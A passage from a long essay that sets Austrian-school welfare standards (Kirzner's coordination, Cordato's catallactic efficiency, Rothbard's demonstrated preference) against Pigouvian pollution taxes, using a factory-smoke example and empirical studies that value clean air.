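The same reasoning applies to the factories. A tax of only $1 a unit would raise the price to $21 and cut sales from 80 units to 79. The buyer who drops out loses less than $1, because the product was worth less than $21 to that person. The other buyers together pay $79 more, which the treasury can give back. The neighbours suffer $30 less harm, and if they pay the buyer who dropped out a dollar, nobody in the town is worse off. An economist who recommends this tax is comparing two attainable states of the same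 town, not comparing the town with an ideal market. The tax would still be worth having if the economist had badly overestimated the harm and it were only $3 a unit.

The small tax also avoids one of the usual Austrian objections, that economists cannot compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In *Toward a Deconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Gordon (1993), of the Ludwig von Mises Institute, corrects a fellow Austrian economist who had claimed that Pareto's standard requires such comparisons. But the tax meets that standard only if somebody compensates the losers, which governments seldom arrange.

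Greenwald and Stiglitz's benchmark is feasible only in that their government knows no more about individuals than an insurer does. But it is also honest, collects taxes at no cost, and knows roughly which goods to tax, so Demsetz could still object that they compare real markets with an idealized government. Because information is imperfect everywhere, their result also confirms Zerbe and McCurdy's point that market failures are everywhere. Proving that some tax could help everyone doesn't show whether the gain is $1.90 a household or a hundredth of a cent, which was Faulhaber's question.

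### Kirzner's coordination

Austrians who reject the mainstream standard still need some way of telling better arrangements from worse ones. Roy Cordato, an American economist of the school, recalls facing this problem as a student in 1978 in the preface to *Efficiency and Externalities in an Open-Ended Universe* (Cordato 2007, first published in 1992). He kept attacking perfect competition in a microeconomics class until his professor asked, "but what do you have to offer in its place?" He had no answer. When he searched the Austrian literature, he found only one explicit theory of efficiency, in an out-of-print book by Kirzner.

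Kirzner (1992), in *The meaning of market process*, gives a later version. He begins with Hayek's point that knowledge of people's wants and resources is scattered among many minds. An individual can use resources well or badly relative to their own aims. But no single mind knows all of a society's aims and resources, so Kirzner thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a society uses its resources efficiently.

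It does make sense to ask whether people have missed a trade. Suppose Jones would rather have some of Smith's food than a day's leisure, and Smith would rather have a day of Jones's labour than the food. If they fail to trade, Kirzner says, they have failed to coordinate. We can see this without adding Jones's satisfaction to Smith's, because each would be better off in their own judgement.

Kirzner admits that so far the standard picks out the same situations as Pareto's. He also raises an objection to it. Perhaps Jones and Smith did not trade because finding each other would have cost more than the trade was worth. In that case they made no mistake. If economists count the cost of acquiring information like any other cost, the same defence applies to every missed trade, and the world is always as good as it could be. Kirzner calls this conclusion "Panglossian", after the character in Voltaire's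 *Candide* who thinks he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

Kirzner escapes from it by distinguishing ignorance that would be expensive to cure from what he calls utter ignorance. Smith may live next door and be easy to ask, but Jones may never have realized there was anything to ask. Jones made a genuine error, and would be surprised to discover it. Kirzner concludes that economists should judge institutions by how well they prompt people to discover such errors. Markets do this well because whoever notices a missed trade can profit from it.

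Suppose the factories' smoke reaches a thousand households and filters costing $10 a unit would stop it. At 80 units the filters would cost $800 and prevent $2,400 of harm. If nobody has thought of this, the town has a coordination failure in Kirzner's sense, which an entrepreneur can correct. An entrepreneur who collected $1 from each household and bought the filters would keep $200, and each household would be $1.40 better off. But if everybody knows about the filters and collecting the money would cost $2 a household, it would take $2,000 to obtain a gain of $1,600. Nobody has overlooked a worthwhile trade, so by Kirzner's standard nothing has gone wrong, even though the smoke does as much harm as in the first case.

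In another chapter of the same book, Kirzner acknowledges that a market's power to coordinate is limited. He describes villagers who move to a city one after another, each with good reason, until the congestion is intolerable. He writes that the theory of markets gives no assurance that such processes will end well. Smoke from many chimneys builds up in a similar way, because each owner's decision is sensible and nobody earns anything by noticing the result.

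Caplan thinks that Kirzner has not escaped Pangloss. Caplan denies that utter ignorance is a coherent idea, and without it, he writes, Kirzner's standard becomes the truism that the world is Pareto-optimal once transaction costs count. People feel surprise when something unlikely happens, even if they knew the odds, as when they win a one-in-a-million jackpot, so ordinary probability can account for the surprise that Kirzner emphasizes. Entrepreneurs may simply be good at searching, and their large profits may reflect skill and luck. Kirzner had answered that nobody can decide to acquire alertness without already having some. Caplan replies that nearly everyone has some and can use it to get more.

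Caplan's jackpot is a poor match for Kirzner's example of Jones, who had never considered trading with Smith and so had put no odds on it. Most people can remember overlooking something in plain view. The real problem with Kirzner's standard is that it is hard to apply. An economist who sees that Jones and Smith do not trade cannot easily tell whether they have overlooked each other or have sensibly decided not to bother, and the two cases call for opposite verdicts under that standard.

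Daniel Klein and Jason Briggeman make another criticism in *Israel Kirzner on Coordination and Discovery*. Kirzner claims that coordination is a clear-cut test of economic goodness and that profitable entrepreneurial action in a market is always coordinative. Klein and Briggeman argue that he cannot make the test that precise, and that economists who discuss the most important things have to accept some looseness, as Adam Smith did. Pollution supports their argument. An entrepreneur who discovers a cheap product and builds a dirty factory to make it coordinates buyers and sellers, but whether the town is better off depends on how the smoke affects the people downwind.

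### Cordato's catallactic efficiency

Cordato's own standard applies to rules rather than trades. He borrowed the word "catallaxy" from Hayek, who used it for the order that arises when many people trade in pursuit of their own aims. An economy has catallactic efficiency to the extent that its institutions encourage people "to pursue their own goals as consistently as possible". In Cordato's view this requires secure private property and freedom to enter any trade, because people need to know which resources they may use and to have prices that reflect what others want. He considers any outcome under these conditions efficient, since he judges the institutions and not the result.

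One surprising consequence appears in the foreword to the book, where the economist Dominick Armentano considers companies that agree to raise their prices. Because the agreement helps the companies achieve their goals, he classes it as efficient if it succeeds and inefficient if it breaks down, without taking into account the customers who pay more.

Whether the factories' smoke is inefficient by this standard depends on who owns what. If the householders have a right to clean air that the courts neglect to enforce, then property is insecure and the smoke is a sign of inefficiency. If the factories have a right to emit smoke, perhaps because they were there before the houses, the same soot and coughing are consistent with perfect efficiency. The standard doesn't determine who ought to have the right, so most of the argument about smoke has to be settled before anyone can apply it.

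Kirzner admired Cordato's book but worried about how Cordato used his standard. In his 1993 review of *Welfare Economics and Externalities in an Open-Ended Universe*, the book's original title, Kirzner warns that an outcome can pass the catallactic test without being good. Citizens might all agree, on ethical grounds, that a market had left them without something they ought to have, yet an economist could say only that the test shows no flaw in the rules. Kirzner adds that secure property rights usually arose through the state's coercive power, so people who want Cordato's framework already rely on reasons that his standard leaves out. He suggests recasting the standard in terms of coordination, by which he means only that people become aware of mutually beneficial trades.

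Gordon objects that both versions assume it is good for knowledge of opportunities to spread, when this often hurts somebody. If other people discover his favourite restaurant, he can't get a table. Kirzner had dealt with a similar case, in which a trader buys a good cheaply in one town to resell in another, and so raises the price for the first town's customers. Kirzner said that these customers are disappointed, but that nobody has prevented a trade that would have benefited both sides at the old price, because sellers now have better offers. That answer preserves the definition of coordination, but it doesn't explain why the disappointed customers should accept it as a measure of their welfare, which was Gordon's question. Gordon thinks that a value-free economics may recommend only changes that harm nobody, and neither standard passes that test.

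He is equally doubtful about stable property rights as a goal. Suppose one state always takes 80% of incomes above $5,000, and another picks a random tax rate between 1% and 10% each year. People can plan more exactly under the first, yet few would choose to live under it. Secure rules are worth having, but so are other things, and Cordato gives no way to weigh them against each other.

### Huerta de Soto's dynamic efficiency

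Jesús Huerta de Soto would judge an economy by how much discovery it produces. Milei, who relies on him heavily, reports his definition of this dynamic efficiency as "the capacity of an economy to drive creativity and entrepreneurial coordination". Milei traces the idea back to the Greek writer Xenophon, who thought that a good manager avoids waste and also increases the estate through trade and enterprise. Economists who look for market failures concentrate on waste.

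This concern is sensible, because a rule's effect on inventors may matter more than its effect on this year's output. The town loses $450 if it leaves the smoke alone, but it would gain far more if somebody invented a cheap filter. A tax could discourage or encourage invention. It takes money that an owner might have spent on experiments, but if it falls on the smoke itself, it also gives the owner a reason to experiment with filters. To find out which effect is larger, somebody would have to estimate how many inventions each rule would bring about, including those nobody has yet thought of.

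Milei avoids that problem by treating respect for property as the test. He argues that regulation is violent, therefore unjust, and therefore dynamically inefficient. But he adds the condition that firms must have reached their position without aggression against anyone. He also cites the Roman jurist Ulpian, who included harming nobody among the principles of law. A factory that covers its neighbours' houses with soot does not obviously meet that condition.

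He would decide which harms to recognise by a rule from Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an economist in Rothbard's tradition, that protects the physical integrity of property but not its value. Soot that eats away a householder's paint damages the property physically, and damage to the householder's lungs is an even clearer injury. But if a house sells for less only because a chimney spoils the view, the owner has no complaint under Hoppe's rule, whereas a Pigouvian would add the spoiled view to the $30.

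## Whether external costs can be measured

Every calculation about the factory town assumes $30 of harm per unit. Nobody there has ever charged or paid that sum, so somebody has to estimate it before the tax office can use it. Many Austrians say that such an estimate is impossible in principle, because a cost exists only in the mind of the person who makes a choice.

James Buchanan, an American economist better known for his work on politics, developed this argument at length in *Cost and Choice* (1969). He did not belong to the Austrian school, but he drew on it and on a group at the London School of Economics who thought about cost in the same way.

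### Cost as a forgone alternative

Essential Scholars' *Subjective Costs* (2023) explains subjective cost with a $15 cinema ticket. A person who buys the ticket gives up the lunch the $15 would have bought, and the cost of the film is the value they place on that lunch. Other people can see the $15 but not how much the filmgoer wanted the lunch, and even the filmgoer never learns how good it would have been.

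The British economist Stephen Littlechild examined social cost from this standpoint in a paper for Spadaro's *New Directions in Austrian Economics* (1978). He listed Buchanan's conclusions that only the person who chooses can bear a cost, that the cost depends on what that person expects at the moment of choice, and that nobody else can measure it.

Taken literally, this means that the factories cannot impose a cost on their neighbours, who have chosen nothing. But that is mostly a matter of vocabulary, and Littlechild does not insist that his definition of cost is better than other people's. The neighbours have still lost something, and a Pigouvian can ask how much money would make up for it. The serious claim is that no outsider can find that amount.

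Buchanan tested this claim on a liquor tax. A man buys ten bottles of liquor a year at $10 each. A tax of $1 a bottle raises the price to $11, and he buys nine. An economist puts his burden at $9.50, counting $9 in tax and fifty cents for the bottle he went without. The economist recommends a flat charge of $9 instead, which would raise the same money and spare him the fifty cents. But Buchanan pointed out that the calculation leaves out two reasons the man might prefer the liquor tax. He can avoid it by drinking less, and he may want other people to drink less.

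The $450 that the factory town loses without a tax is the same kind of triangle. It measures what buyers would pay for the goods and leaves out their opinions about how the town should be run.

If nobody can observe costs, the problem extends well beyond smoke. Caplan cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noticed that it creates a difficulty for Mises and Rothbard, because they rely on subjective cost but also hold that preferences must be shown in action. No action can show how much someone valued the alternative they rejected. Gordon replies that an economist can take account of a cost without knowing its size, since the filmgoer expected the film to be worth more than whatever they gave up to see it.

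Gordon's reply is more useful to Pigouvians than he may have intended. If someone's action shows that they valued one thing more than another, and the second thing has a price, then the action puts a limit on the value of the first, which can't be observed directly. Economists who estimate external costs look for such actions.

### Neighbours who make no choice

Buchanan thought that economists cannot observe how much the victims of pollution value cleaner air, because the victims make no choice that reveals it. He asked how much a housewife would pay to clear the air of the smoke that dirties her washing. People who buy bread keep buying until another loaf is not worth the price, so if bread costs $3, another loaf is worth about $3 to every regular buyer, rich or poor. But the smoke reaches every house in the street, and nobody can buy a little less of it. One housewife might be willing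 to pay $1 for slightly cleaner air and her neighbour $50, and they might still behave the same way. Buchanan wrote that any estimate of what the housewife would pay must be "almost wholly arbitrary" until somebody offers her a real choice.

He thought harm to firms was easier to measure. If smoke forces a commercial laundry to wash its sheets twice, the extra soap and labour appear in its accounts. This is a large exception, because much of the harm on Pigou's list, such as spoiled vegetables and damaged buildings, affects things that people buy and sell.

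An economist could ask the housewife what clean air is worth to her. Littlechild called this an artificial choice and gave several reasons to distrust it. Her answer commits her to nothing, so it may show only what she likes to tell interviewers. An official who guesses on her behalf may be choosing a figure that will look plausible to a superior. If she had never considered that the air could be clean, the question itself changes what she wants, and she may want something different after a month's reflection. Littlechild accepted that an observer can always produce an estimate, but he denied that anybody could show it to be correct.

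He presented the paper at a 1976 conference in Windsor Castle, where some sympathetic listeners asked why a firm may estimate future costs and benefits if a government may not. He answered that the two calculations are equally difficult, but that a firm's owners can eventually count their money, whereas nobody can count a "net social benefit". This is a good reason not to let an agency judge its own success. The argument is weaker when independent researchers can repeat the estimate with other data.

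### Adding one household to another

Some Austrians would object to adding up households' losses even if each loss were known. In his foreword to Cordato's book, Dominick Armentano calls gains and losses "personal, non-comparable, and non-additive". In *An Austrian Theory of Environmental Economics*, published in Mises Daily, Cordato argues that social cost does not exist even as a theoretical concept, because it requires adding different people's valuations.

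If one household would pay $5 for a clean street and another would pay $40, then $45 is the most they would pay between them to have it cleaned. That total measures their combined benefit only if a dollar matters equally to both.

Buchanan expected an affluent housewife to put a higher value on clean air than a poor one, and suggested that the poor one might gladly accept some of her neighbour's smoke in return for money. The same soot therefore does less measured harm in a poor district, and a tax that followed the measurements exactly would encourage factories to move there. An economist can correct for this by counting a poor person's dollar more heavily, but the Austrians are right on this point, because data cannot determine how much more it should count.

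### A polluter who already cares

Buchanan also argued that a tax could do harm even if someone had measured the damage exactly. He imagined that he kept foxhounds and was thinking of buying another for $100. He would get $160 worth of enjoyment from it, and its barking would do $45 of harm to his neighbour. The total cost is $145, so it is better that he buys the hound. He cares about his neighbour and counts the full $45 himself, and still buys it.

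Now the government taxes the hound at $45. His costs rise to $190, so he does not buy it, which wastes a net gain of $15. He also does not buy it if he is less considerate and counts only $16 of the harm, because his costs with the tax are then $161.

The reasoning is sound, but Buchanan acknowledged that it applies mainly between people who know each other. Someone who drops litter in a large city probably does not worry much about strangers, which at least partly restores the case for a tax. The factory case is more like littering. Even a kind owner who counted the $30 could not add it to the price, because competitors sell at $20.

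In another version Buchanan cares nothing for his neighbour but could spend the $100 on something else that he would value at $115. Adding the $45 of harm gives a social cost of $160, equal to the benefit, so it should not matter whether he buys the hound. But he could also have spent the $45 he pays in tax on something he would value at $51.75. This raises his cost to $166.75, so he doesn't buy the hound, and Buchanan concludes that the tax has overcorrected.

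This version is less convincing. If every dollar can bring Buchanan $1.15 worth of enjoyment, the most he would pay for the hound is about $139. The seller wants $100 and the neighbour would need $45, a total of $145. Buchanan could not compensate the neighbour and still come out ahead, so the tax leads to the right outcome by the Kaldor–Hicks test. He reached a different conclusion because he mistakenly added his own enjoyment to his neighbour's dollars, although his argument was about whether costs have a common unit.

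### House prices

A resident cannot buy cleaner air for her street, but she may be able to move to a street where the air is cleaner. Suppose two towns are alike except that one has ten micrograms less dust in each cubic metre of air, and its houses cost $2,000 more. Buyers in that town are paying $200 for each microgram less dust per cubic metre.

Real towns differ in more than dust. A dirty town may have more factory jobs, which push house prices up and hide the effect of the dust. People who don't mind dust may also settle there. An economist therefore needs an event that cleans the air in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to the local housing market.

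Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, studied the effects of the American Clean Air Act. In the 1970s the federal government set a ceiling on total suspended particulates, which are dust, soot and similar matter in the air. Only counties above the ceiling had to impose strict rules on polluters. Chay and Greenstone found that particulates fell considerably and house prices rose in the regulated counties.

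They then used regulation as an instrumental variable, counting only the part of the change in pollution that the rules had caused. The basic step is to divide the rules' effect on house prices by their effect on pollution. If the rules cut particulates by 10% and raised house prices by 3%, each 1% cut raised prices by 0.3%. Their estimates ran from 0.20% to 0.35%. In an earlier version, *Does air quality matter?* (2004), they associated the rules with a $45 billion rise in the value of housing in those counties between 1970 and 1980.

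The method assumes that the rules affected house prices only by cleaning the air. If they also closed factories and drove workers away, prices rose by less than the cleaner air was worth. The method also assumes that buyers notice how clean the air is and know how it affects them. Buyers can see soot on a window sill, but not the finest particles.

Even well-informed buyers may not bid prices up by much if builders respond by adding houses. Chakma and Krause (2024), in *Where does Air Quality Matter?*, studied later federal standards for fine particles. Where building was easy, cleaner air led to more houses and a smaller rise in price. Someone who looked only at prices would conclude that people in those places cared less about the air.

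Studies of house prices give different answers. Sullivan (2016), in *The True Cost of Air Pollution*, compares estimates of what a household would pay for one microgram less dust per cubic metre. One pair of figures is $233 and $260, Chay and Greenstone's is $191, and a third study's, which counts only the smaller particles, is $130. Sullivan calls these values a puzzle because they seem too low. House prices respond clearly to school funding, crime and the risk of childhood cancer, and people plainly dislike dirty air, yet even the highest figures are a fraction of the estimated cost of the deaths it causes.

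The effect of a single plant is easier to isolate. Currie, Davis, Greenstone and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values*, examined 1,600 openings and closings of plants that emit toxic substances. After a plant opened, houses within half a mile lost about 11% of their value, or about $4.25 million in total. Buyers may have been avoiding noise, lorries and an ugly view as well as the fumes. A Pigouvian would count all of these as external costs, but a follower of Hoppe, who thinks property rights protect only the physical integrity of property, would need a separate figure for the fumes, which the fall in house prices doesn't provide.

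### Medicine

People can also protect themselves without moving. Suppose cleaner air lets a woman with asthma spend $20 less on inhalers and stay just as healthy. The cleaner air is worth at least $20 to her, and more if she also coughs less. Economists therefore add what people save on protection to the value of any improvement in their health.

In *Defensive Investments and the Demand for Air Quality* (2017), Deschênes, Greenstone and Shapiro applied this reasoning to a programme that limited nitrogen oxide emissions from more than 2,500 power generators and industrial boilers in the eastern and midwestern United States. Sunlight turns these gases into ozone, which irritates the lungs. The limits began in 2003 and applied only from May to September, because ozone is mainly a summer problem.

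This timetable let the economists combine three comparisons, between summer and winter, between the years before and after the programme began, and between participating states and western states that did not take part. Suppose that in the East spending on medicine rose by $5 a head in winter but only $2 in summer, a difference of $3. If the difference in the West was $1 over the same years, they would attribute the remaining $2 reduction to the programme. A popular new drug would affect this result only if it sold unusually well or badly in eastern summers.

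In a 2012 version of their paper, Deschenes, Greenstone and Shapiro found about 25% fewer summer days with high ozone and a 1.9% fall in spending on prescription drugs. In the published paper they valued the reduction in medicine at about $800 million a year and the reduction in deaths at about $1.3 billion. The savings on medicine therefore made up more than a third of what they estimated people would pay for the cleaner air. They found that the benefits easily exceeded the programme's costs.

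The two sums rest on different kinds of evidence. Pharmacies did sell less medicine, but insurers pay much of the bill in the United States, so a purchase does not show that the patient valued the drug at its full price. The figure for deaths depends on a value for a life, which economists usually infer from the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each take $500 to run an additional one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they accept $5 million for one expected death. Applying that value to people who breathe ozone assumes they feel the same about risk as the workers do, although they did not choose to breathe it for pay.

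### Air purifiers

Buying an air purifier is close to buying clean air. In China, the government subsidised coal heating for people living north of the Huai River. According to *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), pollution was 30% higher in cities north of the river than in those to the south, and purifiers with the strongest filters had a larger market share in the northern cities.

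Ito and Zhang (2020), in *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air*, used these sales to estimate how much extra buyers would pay for a filter that removed more dust. They found that a household would pay $1.34 a year for each microgram per cubic metre removed. Chay and Greenstone's $191 is a single addition to the price of a house, equivalent to about $10 a year at 5% interest, or seven times Ito and Zhang's figure. The studies measured different kinds of dust in different decades, but Buchanan's point about rich and poor housewives would lead one to expect part of the gap.

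A more recent study, *Residential Air Purifiers and the Value of Clean Air* by Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues, shows how easily such calculations go wrong. Researchers usually know what someone paid for a purifier but have to guess how long it runs. If a buyer pays $100 and uses it for 1,000 hours, an hour of clean air seems to be worth ten cents, but if the researcher assumes 500 hours, it seems to be worth twenty. The less use the researcher assumes, the more the buyer appears to value clean air, which is absurd. Asking people how much they use their purifiers does not help much, because their answers are unreliable.

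Chowdhury and colleagues recorded how much households in Dhaka, Bangladesh, actually used their air purifiers, and randomly varied the cost of running them. If a family keeps its purifier on at two cents an hour but switches it off at four, it values an hour of cleaner air at between two and four cents. This is a repeated choice at a known price, like buying bread, and it is the behaviour that Buchanan thought economists could not observe.

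The method still depends on what the family knows. In *Misbeliefs, Experience, and Technology Adoption*, Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 1% of middle-class households in Dhaka owned an air purifier, although they could afford one and the city has some of the worst air in the world. The households believed that indoor air was much cleaner than outdoor air, when it was nearly as dirty, and they were unsure whether purifiers worked. The low ownership rate therefore does not show that they placed little value on clean air.

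Information can quickly change what people do. Krebs and Neidell (2026), in *Household Responses to Private Risk Information*, studied homes where people had installed air-quality monitors and found that indoor fine particles fell by 2.5 micrograms per cubic metre over the next 12 weeks. Littlechild had asked whether an economist should value an improvement by what people believe or by what they would believe if somebody corrected them. A household may value cleaner air differently a few weeks after installing a monitor, so the economist has to choose which valuation to use.

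### How far the choices answer Buchanan

Buchanan went too far when he wrote that there was no means of determining, "even indirectly", what the sufferers' losses were worth to them. People's choices of houses, medicines and filters depend on air quality, so they give some evidence of that value. But each choice only sets a limit on it, and only for the person who made the choice.

A neighbour who buys a $50 filter because of the smoke demonstrates a preference in Rothbard's sense by choosing the filter over the money. This is a problem for the claim that external harm leaves no trace in action. But the purchase shows only that the filter was worth at least $50 to that neighbour on that day. It doesn't show how much more it was worth, or what the neighbour would pay for clean air in the garden, where the filter is no use. It also shows nothing about the family next door, who bought nothing.

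Such limits can still be useful. Suppose the factories' smoke reaches a thousand households. While the factories make 80 units, 200 of those households each spend $3 on filters and extra washing that they would not buy in clean air. That is $600 in all, or $7.50 per unit. If the spending brings them no other benefit, the harm per unit must be at least $7.50, even if the other 800 households don't mind the smoke. Anyone willing to add up dollars across households can therefore get a minimum figure entirely from what people did.

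### The cost of a wrong tax

Cordato argues that the authority setting a Pigouvian tax must know the exact amount of the external cost. It must also know the right price and output for the taxed good and for every other good it affects. In the simple factory example, the tax office needs to know only the $30 external cost, but it will probably get that figure wrong.

The damage from a mistake is easy to calculate. A tax of t dollars raises the price to 20 + t, so the factories sell 80 − t units. That misses the best output of 50 by as many units as the tax misses $30 by dollars. The loss is again a triangle, and its base and height are both the size of the error:

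loss = ½(t − 30)²

| Tax per unit | Units sold | Loss compared with the best tax | Gain compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80 | $450 | $0 |
| $7.50 | 72.5 | $253 | $197 |
| $20 | 60 | $50 | $400 |
| $30 | 50 | $0 | $450 |
| $40 | 40 | $50 | $400 |
| $60 | 20 | $450 | $0 |
| $70 | 10 | $800 | −$350 |

An error of $10 in either direction costs only $50, because the units wrongly made or wrongly prevented are worth close to what they cost. Any tax between $0 and $60 is better than none, so an underestimate still leaves the town better off, but a large overestimate can do more harm than having no tax. A tax of $7.50, based only on what the 200 households spent, achieves $197 of the possible $450. A tax of $70 loses $800, compared with $450 lost with no tax.

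As a general rule, a tax helps if it is less than twice the true harm. The house-price figures that Sullivan compares run from $130 to $260, so the highest is twice the lowest. If they were estimates of the same harm and the true figure lay within that range, a tax set at any of them would almost always do some good and at worst would do none. The estimates based on deaths are much higher, and a tax based on them could easily do harm if the house-price figures were right.

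Suppose the office thinks the harm per unit is equally likely to be $10 or $50. The gain from a tax of t dollars per unit is the harm per unit times t, less ½t². A tax of $30 loses $150 if the harm is $10 and gains $1,050 if it is $50. The average gain of $450 is the highest any tax can achieve. An Austrian could fairly ask how the office arrived at those probabilities.

All this assumes straight-line demand, constant costs, a tax that is free to administer and the same $30 of harm from every unit. If the factories' costs rose steadily with output, sales would respond less to the tax, so the same mistake would do less damage. If demand were curved, the limit might not be $60. For example, if few buyers left when the price rose a little but many left once it passed $50, a tax well below $60 could do more harm than good, because it would mostly prevent sales that were worth making.

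Administrative costs matter more when the gain from a tax is small. If inspectors and paperwork cost the town $100, only taxes between about $3.50 and $56.50 would leave it better off. If they cost $450 or more, no tax would, even if the office knew the exact harm.

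## Rothbard's claim that free exchange always raises welfare

The $450 that the best tax gains for the factory town is the sum of different people's gains and losses in dollars. Murray Rothbard thought economists had no scientific grounds for adding up such gains and losses, and he tried to judge markets and governments without doing so. His essay *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) makes the boldest Austrian claim about welfare, that free exchange always raises it and no act of government can.

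Rothbard began with a problem mainstream economists had already noticed. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins, a British economist, had argued against Pigou that satisfaction has no unit and that comparing two people's satisfaction is an ethical judgement. That left Pareto's standard, under which welfare rises only if someone gains and nobody loses. Melvin Reder, an American economist, complained that because people envy each other, economists could not even say that welfare would rise if everybody had more of everything. Rothbard thought the standard would become usable if economists were stricter about what they accepted as evidence.

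### The argument in steps

1. Only actions show what people prefer. Someone who spends an hour at a concert rather than a film shows that, at that moment, they ranked the concert higher. Rothbard called this demonstrated preference. Answers to questionnaires don't count, because people may lie, and may choose differently when the choice is real.
2. Economists can say that social welfare has risen only if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Rothbard called this the unanimity rule.
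3. Both parties to a voluntary exchange expect to gain from it, since otherwise they would not make it.
4. Economists can ignore the objections of people outside the exchange, who have not shown them in action.
5. The free market is the whole set of voluntary exchanges, so it always raises social welfare.
6. The state lives on taxes, which are compulsory because some people would not otherwise pay them. Every act of the state therefore rests on a loss to somebody, and none can raise social welfare.

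Rothbard concluded that an economist who recommends only what passes the unanimity rule has to support "ultra" laissez-faire.

Rothbard used the rule to dismiss the Kaldor–Hicks test. He argued that the winners must actually compensate the losers, not merely be able to. He doubted that even a real payment could settle the matter, because the recipient has not chosen anything and so has not shown that it makes up for the loss. If the town's treasury sent every buyer a cheque to cover the tax, an economist who followed Rothbard still could not say that the buyers were no worse off. Compensation passes his test only when it is a trade that the loser can refuse, as Coase's rancher could refuse the farmer's $2.50.

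### What an action shows

Caplan replies that people know many of their own preferences without acting on them. He may want ice cream now, but buying it later shows only that he wants it then. Someone who buys a green sweater may know that they were indifferent between it and a blue one, while an observer sees only the purchase. Mises and Rothbard cannot easily dismiss this self-knowledge, because they relied on it themselves when they criticised psychologists who recorded only outward behaviour.

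Walter Block replied to Caplan in 1999 that such wishes are not preferences in the technical sense, which covers only the rankings on which people act, and asked how economists could even know that the wishes exist. Megger (2024), in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*, points out that an action does not reveal a preference with certainty either. An observer at a baptism who knew nothing of Christianity would see somebody pour water on a child's head. The observer would have to interpret the act to know what the parents and the priest want, and we can use the same kind of interpretation to learn about wants on which people have not acted.

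Megger, a Polish scholar sympathetic to much of Austrian economics, examines five possible meanings of demonstrated preference and thinks only one is safe, namely that the economy responds only to preferences people act on. For example, the price of bread depends on how many loaves people buy, and wishing for a loaf doesn't change it. This is true, but nothing about welfare follows from it, since people can be worse off without affecting any price.

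He gives an example similar to the factory town, in which the members of a community heat their houses by burning rubbish. Each would pay a little more for a cleaner method if the others did too, but persuading the others would be more trouble than it is worth, so they all go on burning rubbish. An economist who counts only demonstrated preferences has to conclude that these people don't value clean air enough to pursue it, although they would all prefer that everyone switch.

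Robert Nozick's 1977 objection about cost applies even to identifying which alternative someone gave up. A diner who orders soup instead of salad or pasta never chooses between the salad and the pasta, so no action shows which of them was the opportunity cost of the soup.

Nozick found the same difficulty with indifference. Rothbard excluded indifference from economics because, he argued, anyone who takes one thing rather than another must prefer it. But Austrians also hold to the law that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and two pounds of butter are units of the same good only if the person does not care which one they get. In *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference*, Hans-Hermann Hoppe replied that indifference cannot explain why somebody chose one thing over another, just as something constant cannot explain something that varies. That may be right, but Austrians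 still have to decide which things count as butter before they can apply the law. Wysocki (2021) described the debate as still inconclusive.

If economists may assume that a shopper is indifferent between one pound of butter and another, which no purchase can show, it is hard to see why they may not also assume that people dislike smoke that makes them cough.

### People outside the exchange

Rothbard's example of an outsider is an envious man who hates to see other people benefit. In the essay's last part, *Welfare Economics*, Rothbard gives two reasons for ignoring him. If the man buys and sells, he shows that he benefits from the market himself. And if he says that other people's exchanges make him miserable, he may be joking or lying. Rothbard excluded smoke from the free market by definition, because he regarded it as an invasion of property. The envious man represents people who suffer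 without any invasion of their property, such as a householder whose neighbour puts up an ugly building.

Rothbard's argument is weak because he changed the unanimity rule as he applied it. The rule requires that nobody loses, but he required only that nobody has shown a loss in a form he accepts, and people can lose without showing it in that form. Caplan concludes that, without proof that outsiders don't mind an exchange, an economist who follows Rothbard cannot say that it raises social welfare. He adds that the same doubts could extend to the people making the exchange, because someone who signs a contract might be joking or practising their handwriting.

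Rothbard later conceded part of this. In a passage quoted in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics* (Fegley and Israel, 2024), he wrote that we may know "as historians" that envious neighbours lose by an exchange. But he insisted that economists must confine themselves to demonstrated preference, and so have to declare that social welfare has increased even in such cases.

Caplan quotes a 1977 passage in which Rothbard says that a person cannot demonstrate feelings about other people's exchanges without committing "an invasive act". But a householder who spends $3,000 on a hedge to hide an ugly building has invaded nobody, and has demonstrated a loss just as people living near factories do when they buy filters.

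A follower of Rothbard could answer that buying the hedge was itself a free exchange, from which both the householder and the nursery gained. This is true given that the building was there, but it raises the question of what Rothbard was comparing when he said that exchange makes people better off.

### Better off than what

Fegley and Israel, who defend Rothbard, say that he compared the options open to a person at a single moment, not the person's condition before and after the exchange. In an example they borrow from Jeffrey Herbener, another defender, a man is enjoying dinner with friends until the conversation turns to a subject he dislikes, but he stays to the end. An observer can conclude that at each point he preferred staying to leaving, but not that he was happier at the end than at the beginning.

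Read this way, the claim that the free market always raises welfare means only that people choose what they prefer from whatever is on offer. It doesn't imply that anybody is better off this year than last year, or would be worse off under different laws.

Rothbard extended this claim to cartels. Suppose a town's bakers agree to raise the price of a loaf from $2 to $3. People who keep buying bread show that they prefer a loaf to $3, so each sale still benefits both sides. Rothbard held that no economist can say the customers are worse off than they were last month, because their preferences may have changed. But a government ban on the agreement would demonstrably injure the bakers, so he concluded that it could not raise social welfare.

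Rothbard compared the bakers' options at a single moment but did not do the same for their customers. The bakers lose by the ban because, at that moment, they would rather have the cartel. At the same moment the customers would rather have a $2 loaf, and we can see this without knowing what they wanted last month. Rothbard can leave out their loss only because the bakers are entitled to refuse to sell at $2, while the government, in his view, is not entitled to stop the bakers from forming a cartel.

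Wysocki and Dominiak (2023), in *How Does Justice Relate to Economic Welfare*, used two cases to test the role of such entitlements. In one, a blackmailer offers to keep a secret for $1 million, and the victim pays. Many followers of Rothbard think such blackmail is permissible, since gossip takes nobody's property. The victim prefers paying to exposure, so by Rothbard's reasoning he gains. But he would have been better off if the blackmailer had never heard of him. Wysocki and Dominiak conclude that a just exchange can lower welfare.

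Fegley and Israel reply that the victim cannot choose a world without the blackmailer. Likewise, a woman who buys an apple for $1 gains from the purchase even if she would have preferred a banana but nobody was selling one. They add that gossip magazines also want the secret, and that the victim can bid against them.

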